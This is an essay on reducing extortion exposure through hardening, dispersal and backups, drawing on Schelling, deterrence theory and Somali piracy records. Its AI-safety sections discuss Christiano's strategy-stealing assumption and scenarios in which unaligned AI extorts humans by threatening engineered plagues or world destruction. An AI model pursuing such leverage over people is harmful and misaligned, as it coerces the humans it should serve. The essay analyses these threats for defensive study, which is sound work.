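# Protecting fragile goods so that they are worth less as hostages

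## Why caring about fragile things invites threats

Extortion means threatening to harm something the victim values unless the victim makes a concession. The threatened thing is a hostage, which can be a person, a city, a reservoir or a hospital's records, as long as somebody would give something up to keep it from harm. People have protected such things by building walls, posting guards, keeping copies, spreading what they value over many sites and holding a guarded stock in reserve. When these protections work, they lower the victim's exposure, which is the largest concession the victim would rationally make to avert a credible threat.

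The economist Thomas Schelling set out much of the logic of such threats in *Arms and Influence*, a 1966 book on military strategy. Its first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, argues that to exploit a power to hurt, one has to know what the adversary treasures, and the adversary has to understand which conduct will bring the harm on. The victim also needs some assurance that giving in will avert the harm. Schelling writes, in lines reprinted by the Stimson Center, that the prospect of certain death gives the victim no choice to make. Extortion also requires a victim with something to lose, although an army can fight an opponent who has nothing. In a passage excerpted in Isegoria's *The instruments of war are more punitive than acquisitive*, Schelling writes that force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but suffering requires a victim who can feel pain or has something at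 stake.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) imagine that Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, and she has this leverage only because he cares. Whether or not Bob complies, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, which is what separates extortion from trade.

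Some extortionists seize a hostage before making a demand. A kidnapper has to catch someone, then hide, feed and guard them, and the ransom buys their return. Bodyguards may prevent the kidnapping, and rescuers may end it by force. Other extortionists threaten people where they live, for example with a missile aimed at a city or a stock of engineered plague. They have no captives to look after or return. The victim pays them not to attack, and since they still have the weapon afterwards, they can make the same demand again.

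Cold War strategists thought a great deal about hostages left in place. In June 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at the enemy's forces and spare its civilians, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities. Schelling, excerpted in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), interpreted this to mean that live cities were assets because they gave influence over the enemy, which would be lost if they were destroyed.

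### The strategy-stealing assumption

AI safety researchers came to the same problem from a different question. They worried about a future in which some AI systems pursue goals that people do not share (unaligned AI), while others faithfully serve their principals, the people or groups they act for. They asked whether those principals could compete with unaligned AI.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) starts from a simple case in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One would hope that humans then decide what happens to about 99% of the future. Jessica Taylor had given an argument for that hope. If humans split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and every group can gather influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each of the 100 parties ends up with 1% of the total influence,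 which leaves humans with 99%.

The argument depends on the "if", which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that the humans can decide later what to use the influence for. If the unaligned AI builds factories or sends out space probes, an aligned AI can do the same for its principals, who can decide afterwards what the factories will make. The name comes from the mathematics of games, where the first player can sometimes take over any winning strategy the second player might have had.

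Nobody has proved the assumption, and Christiano doesn't claim to. He treats it as a plausible default that is useful mainly because people can look for ways it fails, and he lists eleven. In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that "assumption" was the wrong word for something people should be working to bring about, and Christiano agreed that the research goal could use a better name. On that reading, protecting the things people care about is one way to make the assumption truer.

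### Human fragility and value-sensitive bargaining

Two of the eleven failures concern threats, and the more literal of them is the one Christiano calls human fragility. People need clean air, crops and working immune systems, but a rival made of machines does not. It can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people live on, and they cannot make the same threat back. Having an equally clever AI on their side does not solve this, because although their AI may know just as much about pathogens, it cannot use them to infect machines.

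In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a security guard to watch over their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what they value. Strategy-stealing is a claim about the labour. Parents can hire a guard as good as a rival's, but their children remain as fragile as before.

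Christiano adds the qualification that machines depend on fragile infrastructure too. An AI needs electricity, chips and the plants that make them, and while people run most of that, a plague would cut off the attacker's own supplies. (He also raises the possibility of storing humans for later revival.) The infrastructure point has force, though probably less with time. Unlike parents who lose a child, a rival with an automated supply chain can replace a burnt-out data centre and lose only the cost of the building.

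Christiano's other exception is value-sensitive bargaining, which does not depend on anybody's biology. Suppose the minority with 1% of the resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split. If it carries out the threat, it loses the 1% of the future it could otherwise expect, while the majority loses 99%. A majority that believes the threat does better to keep half than to lose everything. Schelling had already pointed out in *The Art of Commitment* that the harm to the side making the threat need not matter much, provided the other side believes it.

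Wei Dai models the mechanism as a small game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Two players, A and B, compete for a prize that at most one can win, and they value the outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass, or surrender, which lets B win. Pressing gives A a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing now gives B the 60% chance of victory. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

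The game can be solved by working backwards. If B gets the button, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B presses. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, and B wins outright without anyone pressing the button.

A had the same button as B, and had it first, but unlike B, A preferred losing to ruin. If A valued B's victory at 0 instead of 2, the two players would have matching preferences, and A would press at once and win 60% of the time. Surrender is A's best move only while a world run by B is worth more than 1.8 to A. Within that range, A gives up any chance of winning because it would rather live in B's world than in no world.

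Taylor's symmetry argument fails here because it needs a game in which one side always gains whatever the other loses, and a threat to destroy value breaks that condition. Human fragility has a different root, as a comment on Christiano's post, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, explains. People want to stay alive as well as to have flexible influence over the long run. The difference matters for defence because a shelter may greatly reduce the harm from a plague, but no shelter helps against somebody who can destroy the whole world.

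Christiano qualifies the bargaining threat by arguing that a majority can often simply stop a minority. Beren Millidge, in a December 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop, makes a similar case for a world with many competing AIs. If someone builds a "paper-clipper", the stock example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips, Millidge argues that everybody else has a strong incentive to band together against it, and that an AI more powerful than any single rival can still be far weaker than all of them combined. One sceptical reply was that human habits of cooperation make people exploitable once they have to deal with selfish, fast-copying agents. A coalition that can beat a minority in a contest for resources may also fail to stop it from releasing a pathogen, because the coalition has to find the weapon in time and the weapon may be cheap to make.

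### Where the argument stands

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. His main worry is agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. One can at least bargain with a paper-clipper, which would also rather not waste galaxies in a race, but a locust likes the race. He lists "unique vulnerabilities" among the other failures and gives the need to protect frail biological humans as an example. His general remedy is to constrain the competition by forbidding locust-like agents or keeping them small, but he also finds the amount of central control this would take frightening. Protecting the humans directly would require less control over everyone else.

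In answer to an audience question, he also concedes that the argument is a little "cheat-sy" because he gets to choose the rival. A rival with bad values that also had vulnerable humans to look after would have no advantage in this respect. So the asymmetry exists only between particular pairs of opponents, and how much it matters depends on whether anything like a locust ever becomes powerful.

The replies to Carlsmith's talk mostly concern outer space. One commenter on the LessWrong copy put the chance that space conflict favours the defender at about 80%, because whoever reaches a distant resource first can hold it using few resources. On that view, letting locusts run free would lose perhaps a fifth of the future's value. This argument from distance does not apply to a city threatened by a pathogen. The same commenter gave roughly 40% to the possibility that some agent could cause something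 like vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread and destroy everything it reached. Even an agent with very few resources could then bargain by threatening to destroy everything.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Wei Dai that once alignment is almost completely solved, the contest is close to constant-sum for longtermists, people who give most of their weight to the far future, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. Dai answered that the contest stops being constant-sum if a war could destroy resources, since some parties can credibly threaten to burn the world down and others cannot. The more altruistic party then comes off worse even if negotiation goes smoothly and no one carries out a threat.

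Much of this disagreement depends on whose values are in question. Someone who values only long-run resources gives an extortionist little to threaten. Christiano likewise suggested in 2019, as a first approximation, considering only people's preferences about the long term. But most people care about their own children and the town they live in, and an extortionist will threaten those. Greenblatt allows that copying a rival's strategy may require drastic self-defence, such as living in a "biobunker" while limiting contact with outside ideas. It is doubtful whether living that way counts as holding one's own.

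Moorhouse and MacAskill are closer to Dai's view. They argue that people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat. They also think it is not obvious that rival groups would agree on a legal system that reliably prevents threats, or that such a system would last. They add that they have not studied the subject in depth and that there is little public writing on it, partly because writers fear that discussing threats makes them more likely. Evidence therefore has to come from older kinds of extortion.

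### Denial and punishment

Deterrence theory offers two ways to discourage an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack infeasible or unlikely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment leaves the target as it is and threatens the attacker with severe penalties afterwards. Michael Mazarr (2021), in *Understanding Deterrence*, reports that most classic studies find denial more reliable. Troops in an invader's path are hard to misread, but an aggressor may convince itself that the defender won't retaliate.

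Punishment has further weaknesses against the rivals that worry Carlsmith and Dai. It deters only an attacker who has something it minds losing. A rival bent on growth does own factories, so the threat has some force, but factories can be replaced. The defender also has to know whom to punish, and it may not be able to tell who started an epidemic. Lawrence Freedman, introducing the volume in which Mazarr's chapter appears, notes that retaliation is less straightforward when the defender cannot accurately identify the guilty party, while resilience and protection can still do some good.

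Physical protection is a form of denial. In *Beyond deterrence*, Zilincik and Sweijs (2023) divide denial into four kinds by when it takes effect: destroying the attacker's capabilities in advance, stopping the attack on its way, weakening it at the point of contact, and limiting what the attacker gains even after the damage is done. Hardening, which makes a target harder to seize or damage where it stands, works at the point of contact, as castle walls did. Redundancy, meaning spare capacity or alternative routes that keep a service running when parts fail, works after the damage. So do backups and protected reserves, which let the victim restore or rebuild what the attack destroyed. Dispersal also works after the damage, because the loss of one site leaves the others out of reach of the same attack.

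Denial fits extortion imperfectly. An invader wants territory, so a defence that holds the territory denies the invader's goal. An extortionist wants a concession, not the ruins, so protection has to make the victim less willing to concede, and the extortionist has to know that it has. Zilincik and Sweijs also observe that measures which take effect after the damage often deny the attacker a gain without imposing a serious penalty. An extortionist who gets nothing from a well-prepared victim may therefore have lost very little by making the demand, and can try another victim.

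## How much a threat can extract, and what defence changes

Walls, spare sites and backups reduce a victim's exposure by different routes, and a short formula puts them on one scale. The formula is a deliberate simplification and doesn't come from the literature. For a credible one-off threat, exposure is

M = p × f × (1 − r) × V

V is the value at stake and p is the chance that the attack succeeds. A successful attack takes a share f of the value, and the victim can later restore a share r of what was taken. A victim who refuses should therefore expect to lose pVf(1 − r). A risk-neutral victim, who minds a 50% chance of losing 100 as much as a certain loss of 50, will pay up to this expected loss to avoid the attack.

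Suppose a town has a store of medicines worth 1,000 to it. An attack would have an 80% chance of permanently destroying the whole store, so the town would pay up to 800 to prevent it. The table shows how this amount changes as the town adds defences one at a time, and then when the attacker gets a better weapon.

| Situation | p | f | r | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 800 |
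| Stronger walls | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 400 |
| Walls, and ten separate sites | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 40 |
| Walls, ten sites, and 75% restorable | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 10 |
| The same, but one weapon reaches all ten sites | 0.4 | 1 | 0.75 | 100 |

In the last row, the town still has its walls, its ten sites and its means of restoration, but f is back to 1 and exposure has risen tenfold. If the weapon also ruined the means of restoration, exposure would be 400 and only the walls would still be reducing it.

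Because the terms multiply, halving p always halves exposure, but the size of the reduction depends on what the town has already done. Walls reduce exposure by 400 if the town builds them first, but by only 10 if it builds them last, when exposure is already down to 20.

Defences also compete for the same money. *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) models a defender who divides one budget between adding spare elements and protecting each of them, while the attacker chooses how many to attack. If paying for ten sites left the town with no money for walls, p would stay at 0.8 and exposure would be 80 instead of 40. That is still a fifth of what it would be with walls alone, but extra sites won't always be such good value. In *Separation in homogeneous systems with independent identical elements* (Levitin and Hausken, 2010), whether separation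 is worthwhile depends on its cost, on both sides' budgets, and on how strongly extra effort affects who wins the contest.

The value of walls also depends on how sharply the chance of winning rises with strength. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, assumes that the stronger side in a war has a disproportionate advantage. In Nakao's illustration, a defender with a quarter of the aggressor's strength wins about 1.5% of the time, one with half its strength wins 11%, and an equal wins half. Nakao concludes that a very weak defender should spend nothing on denial and rely on punishment. But the model covers only denial that works by winning the fight. A weak town could still gain a good deal from a backup, because a backup is useful after the town has lost.

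### When a threat stops paying

A threat is worth making only if the expected payment exceeds the attacker's cost, c. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) points out that people have to keep a promise when it works, but have to carry out a threat only if the victim defies it. So c includes the risk of having to carry out the attack, as well as the weapon, the planning and the danger of arrest.

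Let c be 15. The unprotected town offers an attacker a profit of up to 785. Walls reduce this to 385 and ten sites reduce it to 25, but the attacker still gains by making the demand. Being able to restore 75% of the loss cuts exposure from 40 to 10. This saves the town at most 30 in payments, much less than the walls did, but the threat now costs more than it can bring in. A rational attacker drops it or moves on to a less protected victim. The town also avoids the risk that talks break down and the attack goes ahead. If the town had stopped at an exposure of 16, it would still have faced the demand.

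The same defences won't remove every threat. If the good were worth a million instead of a thousand, exposure after all three measures would be 10,000, so the measures would do little to deter an attacker with a cost of 15.

Dispersal also has to pass a threshold before it deters an attacker. Suppose p is 0.4, nothing can be restored, and threatening each site costs the attacker 20. If the 1,000 is spread equally over n sites, the exposure at each is 400/n. At 20 sites this equals the attacker's cost, so dispersal deters only with more than 20 sites. If the town could restore 75% of any loss, six sites would be enough.

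Threatening many sites at once doesn't help the attacker here, because the cost rises in proportion to the amount they can demand. But if the attacker could buy a weapon that reached every site for a single payment of 20, they could demand up to 400 however many sites there were. Dispersal works by making the attacker pay again for each site, so it does little against a contagious pathogen. The goods also have to be spread fairly evenly. If one site held half the medicines, exposure there alone would be 200, and the attacker would target that site.

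M is a ceiling, and attackers will often get less. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) applies standard bargaining theory to criminals who lock a victim's files. If they can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, they can set the ransom arbitrarily close to the victim's willingness to pay. If the victim can make counter-offers, the ransom depends on how much each side loses from delay, and it stays close to the ceiling when the criminals lose almost nothing by waiting. An exposure below c therefore makes a threat unprofitable however well the attacker bargains, and an exposure slightly above c may still deter a poor bargainer.

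Some useful defences do not lower exposure. In 1976 the game theorist Reinhard Selten modelled a kidnapper who demands a ransom from a hostage's family, which then makes an offer. The lower the offer is relative to the demand, the more likely the kidnapper is to kill the hostage in a rage, up to a maximum probability, a, if the family offers nothing. *Kidnapping Model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) gives the kidnapper's best demand as a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − q), where W is the family's loss if the hostage dies and q is the chance that the police later catch the kidnapper.

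With W at 1,000, a at 0.5 and q at 0.2, the demand is about 417. If better policing raises q to 0.5, the demand rises to 667, because the family gets its money back when the police make an arrest and so is willing to pay more. But the kidnapper's expected profit is a/(1 + a) × W − qX, where X is the cost of being caught after releasing the hostage. If X is 1,000, better policing turns an expected gain of 133 into an expected loss of 167, so the kidnapping does not happen. In an extension of the game, Iqbal and his co-authors let the chance of capture after a killing differ from the chance after a release, and find that raising only the chance after a killing does not make the family more willing to pay.

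### Copies that fail together

The town's exposure falls from 400 to 40 only if an attack on one site leaves the other nine unharmed. Independence matters just as much for copies. Suppose a library keeps three copies of a record, each with a 10% chance of loss. If the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

If there is also a 5% chance of a common-cause failure, one event that destroys every copy, the chance of losing everything becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. A fourth copy lowers it only to 5.01%, and adding more copies can never bring it below 5%. With three copies, halving the chance of the shared event lowers it to 2.6%.

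Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades, since a reactor depends on backup pumps and generators that must not all fail at once. The risk-assessment handbook of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes a simple method that assumes a fixed fraction of each part's failures also disable all the similar parts. If each of three pumps has a 10% chance of failure, and one in ten of those failures is shared, the chance of losing all three is about 1.1%, roughly ten times what it would be if the pumps failed independently.

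Parts that share working conditions, surroundings, a design or manufacturer, or maintenance can fail together. Using different kinds of parts helps, but they may still have similar components. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps of one system had similar packing, which failed on both.

*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* models the same effect for data mirrored on two disks. If the owner checks the disks for hidden damage three times a year and their faults are independent, the chance of losing the data within 50 years is 0.8%. If a fault on one disk makes a fault on the other arrive ten times sooner, the chance rises to 7.8%. Without any checks, it is 79% even if the faults are independent. The causes of shared loss in the paper are often mundane. An archive may lose the one key that encrypts every copy, or entrust every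 copy to one organisation that closes. A fast-spreading worm can also infect them all.

These models mostly describe accidents, whereas an extortionist causes failures deliberately. The town's ten sites might use the same lock or the same supplier. A clever attacker looks for shared weaknesses like these, even ones that would cause trouble by chance only once in twenty years, and once the attacker has found one, the 5% no longer means much. Engineers' figures for common causes are best read as a minimum when somebody is trying to cause the failure.

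### Some of a kind, or each one

So far, each tenth of the medicine store has been worth a tenth of the total. People value some things differently. A botanist may mainly want a rare orchid to survive somewhere and not much mind which plants do, while a parent wants each child to live.

Suppose a population is split into ten equal groups, each with an independent 10% chance of being wiped out in an accident. Somebody who cares about every individual expects to lose a tenth of them, the same as if they all lived in one place with a 10% risk. For somebody who cares only that some survive, splitting them up cuts the chance of disaster from one in ten to one in ten billion.

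Extortion widens the gap between a victim who cares about every individual and one who cares only about the survival of the kind. In the earlier example, a value of 1,000 is spread over ten sites, and each attack succeeds with probability p = 0.4. If the attacker threatens all ten sites in separate attacks, the first victim expects to lose 400 and would pay up to that. The second loses the 1,000 only if all ten attacks succeed, which happens about once in 10,000 times, and so would pay about 0.1. Dispersal therefore removes almost all of the hostage's value when only survival of the kind matters, provided the attacks are independent. When every individual matters, it only forces the attacker to mount ten attacks.

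The restorable share, r, differs in the same way. If a zoo breeds a species back from a few guarded pairs, it may restore nearly everything for someone who wanted the species to exist. It restores nothing for someone who loved the animals that died. (Whether a perfect copy can ever make up for a lost original is a further question, and it arises for buildings and paintings too.)

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about catastrophes that kill everyone or nearly everyone. Most did not find human extinction uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. More did when the question was about an animal species. This suggests that many people value animals as kinds and people as individuals, although the study asked for moral judgments, not what anyone would concede to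 a blackmailer. If the same attitudes shape concessions, dispersal will do more to protect the botanist's orchids than to calm a government whose citizens are under threat.

### Baumann's conditions for extortion

Tobias Baumann, who studies how conflicts between powerful agents could cause vast suffering, has written some of the few general analyses of when extortion works. In his *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to do so unless Bob sends her $1,000.

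Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the threatener could gain more than she could lose, giving in would cost the victim less than the further loss he risks by refusing, and carrying out the threat would hurt him more than her. Alice's threat against Bob meets all three conditions. She stands to gain $1,000 and to lose $500, a ratio of 2. Giving in costs Bob $1,000, while refusing could cost him a further $9,000, a ratio of about 0.11. Pressing the button hurts Bob 20 times as much as it hurts Alice.

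By the exposure formula, Bob would pay up to $10,000 and Alice's cost is at most $500, so here too the threat is worth making. But Baumann thinks a demand for $9,000 would be unreasonable, because paying it would be almost as bad for Bob as having Alice press the button. A risk-neutral Bob should still pay if he is certain that she would press it. Baumann's limit amounts to half of what Alice threatens to destroy, which is also the most a risk-neutral Bob would pay if he thought she had only an even chance of pressing the button. Selten's kidnapper also expects to get less than half of what the hostage is worth to the family. Half may be a better estimate than the full amount when victims have real doubts about the threat, as they usually do.

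The harm ratio is harder to defend as a separate condition, because it follows from the other two if a dollar is worth the same to Alice and Bob. The demand has to be more than Alice's cost and less than half of Bob's loss, so Bob's loss must be more than twice Alice's cost. Baumann illustrates the condition with a button that would also destroy all of Alice's money, but that button lowers the gain ratio to 0.1, which would rule out the threat anyway.

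Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, rejects the idea that a threat must hurt the victim more than the person making it. In a simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States blockades Cuba and threatens to fight if Soviet ships run the blockade. The Americans would lose 10 from a war and the Soviets 5. The Soviets still back down, because they lose only 2 by doing so and know the Americans would rather fight than accept a humiliation they count as a loss of 15. Each side compares its own options, so it doesn't matter which side a war would hurt more. The person making a threat needs a reason to carry it out, and Alice may not have one, since she gains nothing by pressing the button once Bob has refused. The harm ratio is at best a rough guide to whether such a reason exists.

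Baumann's remedies mostly change the extortionist's incentives. Potential victims can form a coalition to punish threats, hide what they care about, or build up assets that an extortionist can't use, such as a PhD. Physical protection instead reduces the harm a threat can do. If Bob could recover 90% of his money, the button would cost him only $1,000, so he would gain nothing by paying $1,000 to avoid that loss.

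Retaliation can deter a small demand but increase what the victim stands to lose. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it in return, Alice's gain ratio drops from 2 to 0.4 and her $1,000 demand looks foolish. But a fight would now cost Bob $11,000 instead of $10,000, so his exposure has gone up, and Alice could try asking for $5,000. Baumann leaves open how extortionists would choose the size of their demands. Backups avoid this risk because they lower exposure without making a fight any worse.

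Baumann has also proposed, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, that an AI system could adopt a strong dislike of something harmless, such as a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Extortionists would then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill people, so nobody would die if they carried out the threat. But the AI would give up as much as before to prevent it. Baumann says this is intentional, because making threats less profitable might provoke punishment. Unlike a surrogate goal, which makes the attack harmless but leaves exposure unchanged, physical protection lowers exposure and so makes the attack less worth threatening.

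Baumann's idea of "splitting up" looks closer to dispersal. Suppose instead of Bob there are ten people with $1,000 each. Baumann thinks this might make extortion harder or easier, depending on whether the ten work together, and says he isn't confident that it helps.

The formula supports this doubt. If Alice has to pay $500 for each person she threatens, she can still make up to $500 from each, or $5,000 in all, compared with $9,500 from Bob. The threats would stop being profitable only if the money were split among more than 20 people, each holding less than $500. This protection doesn't require many owners, since Bob could get it by keeping his money in 21 places, as long as Alice had to pay separately to reach each one.

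People respond differently to a joint threat when the goods have separate owners. Suppose one press of the button would ruin all ten goods, and Alice says she will press it unless every owner pays. If each of the others is 90% likely to pay, the chance that all nine do is only about 39%. An owner's payment therefore buys a 39% chance of safety, worth $387, rather than certain safety, worth $1,000. This gives each owner a reason to hold back, which makes paying look even less useful to the others.

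Splitting up can also weaken retaliation. If the other nine would each impose a $100 loss on Alice for carrying out a threat against any one of them, pressing the button would cost her $1,400, more than she could get from that person. If they wouldn't retaliate, she can extort them one by one, as Baumann suggests may happen with ransomware. A town with ten storehouses and one council avoids this problem, so it seems safer to divide the goods than the decision about whether to pay.

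### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers a single threat, but real victims also have to consider future ones. Suppose each payment brings a 50% chance of another demand of the same size, while refusing would end the matter after one attack. A victim who pays every time will pay twice on average. If the expected loss from refusing is 400, the victim should therefore pay at most 200 each time.

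There is evidence that payment attracts further demands. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) compared countries that gave in more often with countries that gave in less often. They estimate that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978.

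Governments therefore have a reason to announce that they never pay. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) analysed when this commitment makes sense. According to *Terrorism and game theory* (2003), the pledge works in their model only if terrorists believe it, know what they are facing, gain nothing except through negotiation, and meet defences strong enough to stop them taking hostages at all. The 2003 paper expresses doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice. Protection could at least make the pledge more believable, because a town that stands to lose 10 will find it easier to refuse than one that stands to lose 800, and attackers can work that out.

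Attackers have reputations as well. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) includes both the credibility of the criminal's threat and the victim's trust that payment will bring the data back. Suppose the town expects a 90% chance of attack if it refuses and a 20% chance if it pays. Payment reduces the risk by only 70 percentage points, so an exposure of 400 shrinks to 280. An extortionist who keeps promises can charge more. A reputation for giving discounts reduces what an extortionist can charge, and *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* warns criminals that if they lower the ransom for one victim, every other victim will want the same.

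Some threats are bluffs. Slantchev points out that a challenger who would never attack can still win if the other side can't tell. A bluffer may not need a working weapon and doesn't have to pay for an attack, so its cost can be far below 15, and an exposure of 10 might still tempt it. Even if defences deter everyone able to do the damage, the town may still get threatening letters from people who can't.

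Few victims are risk-neutral when they could lose everything. Economists often represent this by valuing wealth at its square root, so that each coin matters more when fewer are left. If the town values its store this way and has no other wealth, it would pay up to 640 to avoid a 40% chance of losing it all, while a risk-neutral town would pay up to 400. With the store spread over ten sites and one of them under threat, it would pay about 41, only slightly more than a risk-neutral town. Dispersal is therefore worth more to a risk-averse town, because it removes the risk of losing everything, which the town would have paid an extra 240 to avoid.

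## Making people and places harder to seize

Hardening lowers p, the chance that an attack succeeds, but an attacker with tools and time can get through almost any barrier. Barriers delay attackers, which helps only if somebody notices the attack and can arrive before it is over.

Suppose the town's medicine store has a fence that takes an intruder ten minutes to cut and a door that takes another five, and the police are twelve minutes away. If an alarm sounds when the intruder starts on the fence, the police arrive with three minutes to spare. If the only alarm is on the door, they arrive seven minutes late. Moving the alarm to the fence would save the medicines, but making the door twice as strong would not, because the police would still arrive two minutes late.

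When the target is a person, the defender can add a refuge where people can hold out after an attacker gets in. Merchant ships off Somalia have relied on detection, delay, refuge and response in sequence. They make a good test case because Somali pirates seize ships and crews for ransom, and because the International Maritime Bureau (IMB) has monitored piracy worldwide since 1991.

### How a crew holds out

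Somali pirates attack from skiffs, small open boats often launched from a captured fishing vessel, and have to climb the side of a moving ship. Shipping companies and navies drew up precautions called Best Management Practices. Emma Welch's *Fighting Maritime Piracy* lists sailing at full speed through dangerous waters, which gives pirates less time to board, as well as removing ladders and fitting razor wire to slow them down. Ships also report to naval centres ashore, which can pass on an alarm.

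Armed guards put pirates at risk. RANE, a risk-intelligence firm, describes four-man teams who fire tracer rounds as a warning, then shoot at the skiff's engine, and shoot to kill only as a last resort. By the end of 2011 guards had defended ships against hijackers 58 times, and RANE knew of no guarded ship that pirates had taken. In 2011 pirates took about 12% of the ships they attacked. At that rate they would have taken roughly seven of the 58 guarded ships, and the chance of their taking none would have been below one in a thousand.

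Luck is therefore a poor explanation, although owners who pay for guards probably also fit the wire and keep a better lookout. The record also comes from professional teams on merchant ships. In October 2026, twelve pirates seized the *Azini*, an Iranian fishing dhow that reportedly had two Somali security guards aboard, according to MarineLink's *Somali Pirates Hijack Iranian Dhow, Marking Fourth Off Somalia in 2026* (2026).

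If pirates board a merchant ship, the crew can retreat to a citadel, a locked safe room, and cut off the pirates' control of the ship. The pirates then have no hostages and a ship they cannot sail home, while a warship may be on its way. RANE counted 11 crews who used this tactic successfully in 2010 and 16 in 2011. In the 2011 cases, either the pirates abandoned the ship or a navy captured them.

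The *Beluga Nomination*, a German-owned cargo ship with a crew of 12, was the exception. Pirates attacked it on 22 January 2011, 390 nautical miles north of the Seychelles, and the crew locked themselves in the citadel, the ship's safe room. EU NAVFOR (2011), the European Union's naval force, said its nearest warship had been more than 1,000 nautical miles away, waiting to escort a food-aid vessel, and that using a citadel "does not guarantee a military response". gCaptain reported that after about 48 hours the pirates opened the citadel's ceiling and took the crew hostage.

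The owner of the Beluga Nomination protested that no help had come in two and a half days, according to a statement in HeavyLift PFI's *Beluga Shipping subject to piracy once again*. A Danish frigate tried to free the ship on 26 January, but the pirates already had the crew. The shooting killed one pirate and fatally wounded a seafarer, according to PortNews' *Two of MV Beluga Nomination crew are reported missing, one deadly wounded*. EU NAVFOR announced that the pirates released the ship on 13 April, after 81 days.

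The *Beluga Nomination* had registered with the naval centre and reported its position, and its citadel, or safe room, held for two days, but the response took longer. A warship making 25 knots needs 40 hours to cover 1,000 nautical miles, so even one that left at once would have arrived only a few hours before the breach. RANE concludes that citadels depend on help within about 24 hours, which at 25 knots means having a warship within 600 nautical miles. If citadels held for 48 hours, that radius would double and each warship could cover four times the area. On the open ocean, doubling the time a citadel holds can therefore help as much as sending four warships instead of one, as long as the navy agrees to come.

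A refuge also makes rescue safer, because soldiers can storm the ship without hostages in the line of fire while the crew are behind steel. The Danish frigate no longer had this advantage.

Citadels, the locked steel rooms where crews shelter, work partly because pirates have to limit the force they use. RANE doubted that pirates would adopt much heavier weapons, since they need a seaworthy ship to get home and an unharmed crew and cargo to bargain with. An extortionist who threatens to destroy a target where it stands has no such reason for restraint, so a citadel is little use against someone prepared to sink the ship.

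### Attacks and hijackings

The IMB's figures allow a rough test of how much these measures achieved. Claims Journal published the IMB's Somali totals for 2010 and 2011. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Piracy falls in 2012* (2013) and *Somali pirate clampdown caused drop in global piracy, IMB report reveals* (2014) give the totals for the next two years. The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Piracy in 2026 Fell to 1992 Levels Despite Somalia-Yemen Surge* (2026) gives the 2026 figures.

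| Period | Attacks | Hijackings | Hijackings per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 219 | 49 | 22.4% |
| 2011 | 237 | 28 | 11.8% |
| 2012 | 75 | 14 | 18.7% |
| 2013 | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| January to September 2026 | 15 | 8 | 53.3% |

In 2011 pirates attacked more ships than in 2010 but hijacked far fewer. At the 2010 success rate, the 237 attacks in 2011 would have produced 53 hijackings instead of 28, so the drop came entirely from a lower success rate.

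In 2012, attacks fell by 68% to 75, but the success rate rose. Pirates hijacked 14 ships, compared with the roughly nine expected at the 2011 rate. They may have become more selective and avoided guarded ships, or the rise may be chance. Attacks fell by another 80% in 2013.

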